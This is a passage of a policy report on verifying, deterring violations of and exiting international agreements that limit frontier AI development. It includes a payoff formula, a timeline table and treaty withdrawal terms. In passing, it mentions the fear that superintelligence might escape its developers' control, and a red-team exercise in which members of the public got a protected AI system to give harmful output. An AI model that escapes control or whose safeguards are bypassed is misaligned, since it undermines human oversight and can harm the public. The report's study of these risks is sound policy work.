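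The third problem is knowing when to attack. AI takes over research gradually, so a country can advance in steps that are each too small to justify a war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake it for a sprint to superintelligence. They could also miss a real breakthrough; DeepSeek's R1 model surprised many officials. Each government might strike early because it expects the other to.

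Suppose a government thinks domination by its rival would be five times as bad for it as an attack that prevented this. It does better to attack whenever it puts the chance of domination above 20 per cent. If its estimates are accurate, about four out of five attacks launched just above that level would hit projects that would not have led to domination.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself, and that clear steps of escalation would reduce them. They argue that vague threats can work, since no rival has taken down the American power grid even though the United States has never said exactly how it would respond. They say most projections give rivals months or years to react once AI begins to automate its own research, and they expect threats of sabotage to push governments into accepting inspections and enforceable agreements.

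MIRI objects that this last argument is circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat. An existing agreement would partly solve this problem by providing inspectors and a defined limit. MIRI recommends drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders can see these activities more easily, and could respond while a violator was further from a dangerous system. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that deterrence would be stable only if each side could both observe and sabotage the other's projects.

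### How much time is there?

Finke puts American AI models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The nuclear cases moved much more slowly than that.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Exposure of North Korea's breach to the first UN nuclear sanctions | About 170 months |
| Exposure of Iran's breach to the first UN sanctions | 52 months |
| Formal finding against Iran to the first UN sanctions | 15 months |
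| 10,000 H100s performing 10²⁶ FLOP | About 9.5 months |
| American lead over China | About 7 months |
| Fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far | About 4 months |
| Notice of withdrawal that Finke recommends | 4 months |
| Restoring sanctions on Iran by snapback, once triggered | 30 days |
| 10,000 H100s performing 10²⁴ FLOP | About 3 days |

If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall to about a ninth in the 15 months between the finding against Iran and the sanctions. Over 52 months it would fall more than 2,000-fold. An agreement that restricted research would slow this decline, but a response that took as long as those in the nuclear cases would still probably come too late.

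Finke recommends four months' notice for lawful withdrawal, based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre. Members would need to be free of the limit before that country catches up. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale centre takes 12 months, but one developer has completed a leading centre in about four, so Finke uses the shorter time. In a study of 86 international agreements, about 28 per cent had notice periods shorter than four months. The Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice, which suited battleships because they took years to build.

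The figure would change if data centres became faster to build, or if the members had advance warning of new ones. Four months' notice also favours the leader. If the United States gave notice while seven months ahead, China would have only four months to prepare for a race it was already losing. The United States would have the same four months if China gave notice, but it would already be ahead.

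### A small lead or a decisive one

The size of the possible gain affects what a response has to achieve. Suppose a response cancels everything the cheat has gained (G) and adds a penalty of 20. In the deterrence formula, L is then G + 20, so cheating is deterred when

p × q > G ÷ (G + 20)

If cheating brings a small, temporary lead worth 10, the chance of being both caught and stopped has to exceed 33 per cent to deter it. Inspections and penalties agreed in advance might achieve that. If cheating brings lasting dominance worth 1,000, the chance has to exceed 98 per cent, and no inspection system is likely to be that reliable. A cheater that expected a one in 20 chance of achieving dominance would value the attempt at 50, which lowers the required chance to 71 per cent.

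Dominance also changes the meaning of q, which now counts only responses that arrive before the violator is strong enough to ignore them. Other governments would not risk war over a small lead, and might not need to. But *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that a state that expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage might accept even a risk of nuclear war to prevent it. The threat of force therefore becomes more believable as the gain grows, but a mistaken attack could be catastrophic.

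Fear of losing control of AI could instead discourage cheating. In a RAND model, the decision to speed up development is a trade-off between the perceived benefits of being first and the perceived risks. If leaders believed that superintelligence might escape their control, cheating would be worth less to them, and a weaker response could deter it.

Researchers disagree about which kind of lead is more likely. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a sudden jump will leave one country far ahead, and note that rivals could steal its models or protect their nuclear forces. Mazarr expects AI to advance in many uneven steps, with scientific and industrial uses taking years to develop. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that automated research could turn a short lead into a decisive one. If automation made progress ten times as fast, a seven-month lead would equal nearly six years of progress at the old pace.

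If Mazarr is right, governments have less need to respond quickly. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects while making their societies more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience, to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. In the formula, resilience lowers G because a cheat's lead gives it less power over others. But Mazarr also suggests hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure to protect it from attack, which would make an agreement harder to verify.

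### Relaxing the limits and leaving

Leaders will hesitate to agree to limits on AI if they see no acceptable way out. Finke surveyed the exit rules of major arms and environmental agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris climate agreement, and found none that set a goal that, once met, would end the agreement. The rules mostly cover what happens when a member wants to leave early.

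An AI agreement could keep its limits in place until there was evidence that development had become safe, but such evidence is hard to define. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output. None succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. An agreement that relaxed its limits based on the first test would have done so too soon.

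The parties could instead wait for a period with few AI accidents or attacks before ending the limits. One database recorded 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. But a government that wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents, and a good record with restricted systems would not show that stronger ones were safe. Scher and colleagues include a jointly monitored global AI project among their conditions for ending the limits. Finke thinks such a project could reduce competition but might require unprecedented cooperation. Any country whose participation was essential could also keep the limits in place by refusing to join.

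Finke recommends an initial five-year term. During this time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. A member could also leave early, on four months' notice, because of extraordinary events.

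A short term makes joining less risky, but it favors any party that wants the limits to end. If extension needs everyone's consent, that party can reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to expire. MIRI's draft instead favors a party that wants to keep the limits, because either the United States or China can keep them in force indefinitely. Companies that expect the agreement to expire could also spend the last year preparing for a race. As algorithms improved over the five years, the parties might have to tighten a compute limit before they could safely relax it.

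Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Without a clause, a member threatened by an outsider could not easily plead a fundamental change of circumstances, because the negotiators would have foreseen the danger. The negotiators could instead write a narrow clause that let members withdraw if a named danger arose, such as a non-member building a data centre large enough to exceed the limit, but not whenever they thought they could win a race.
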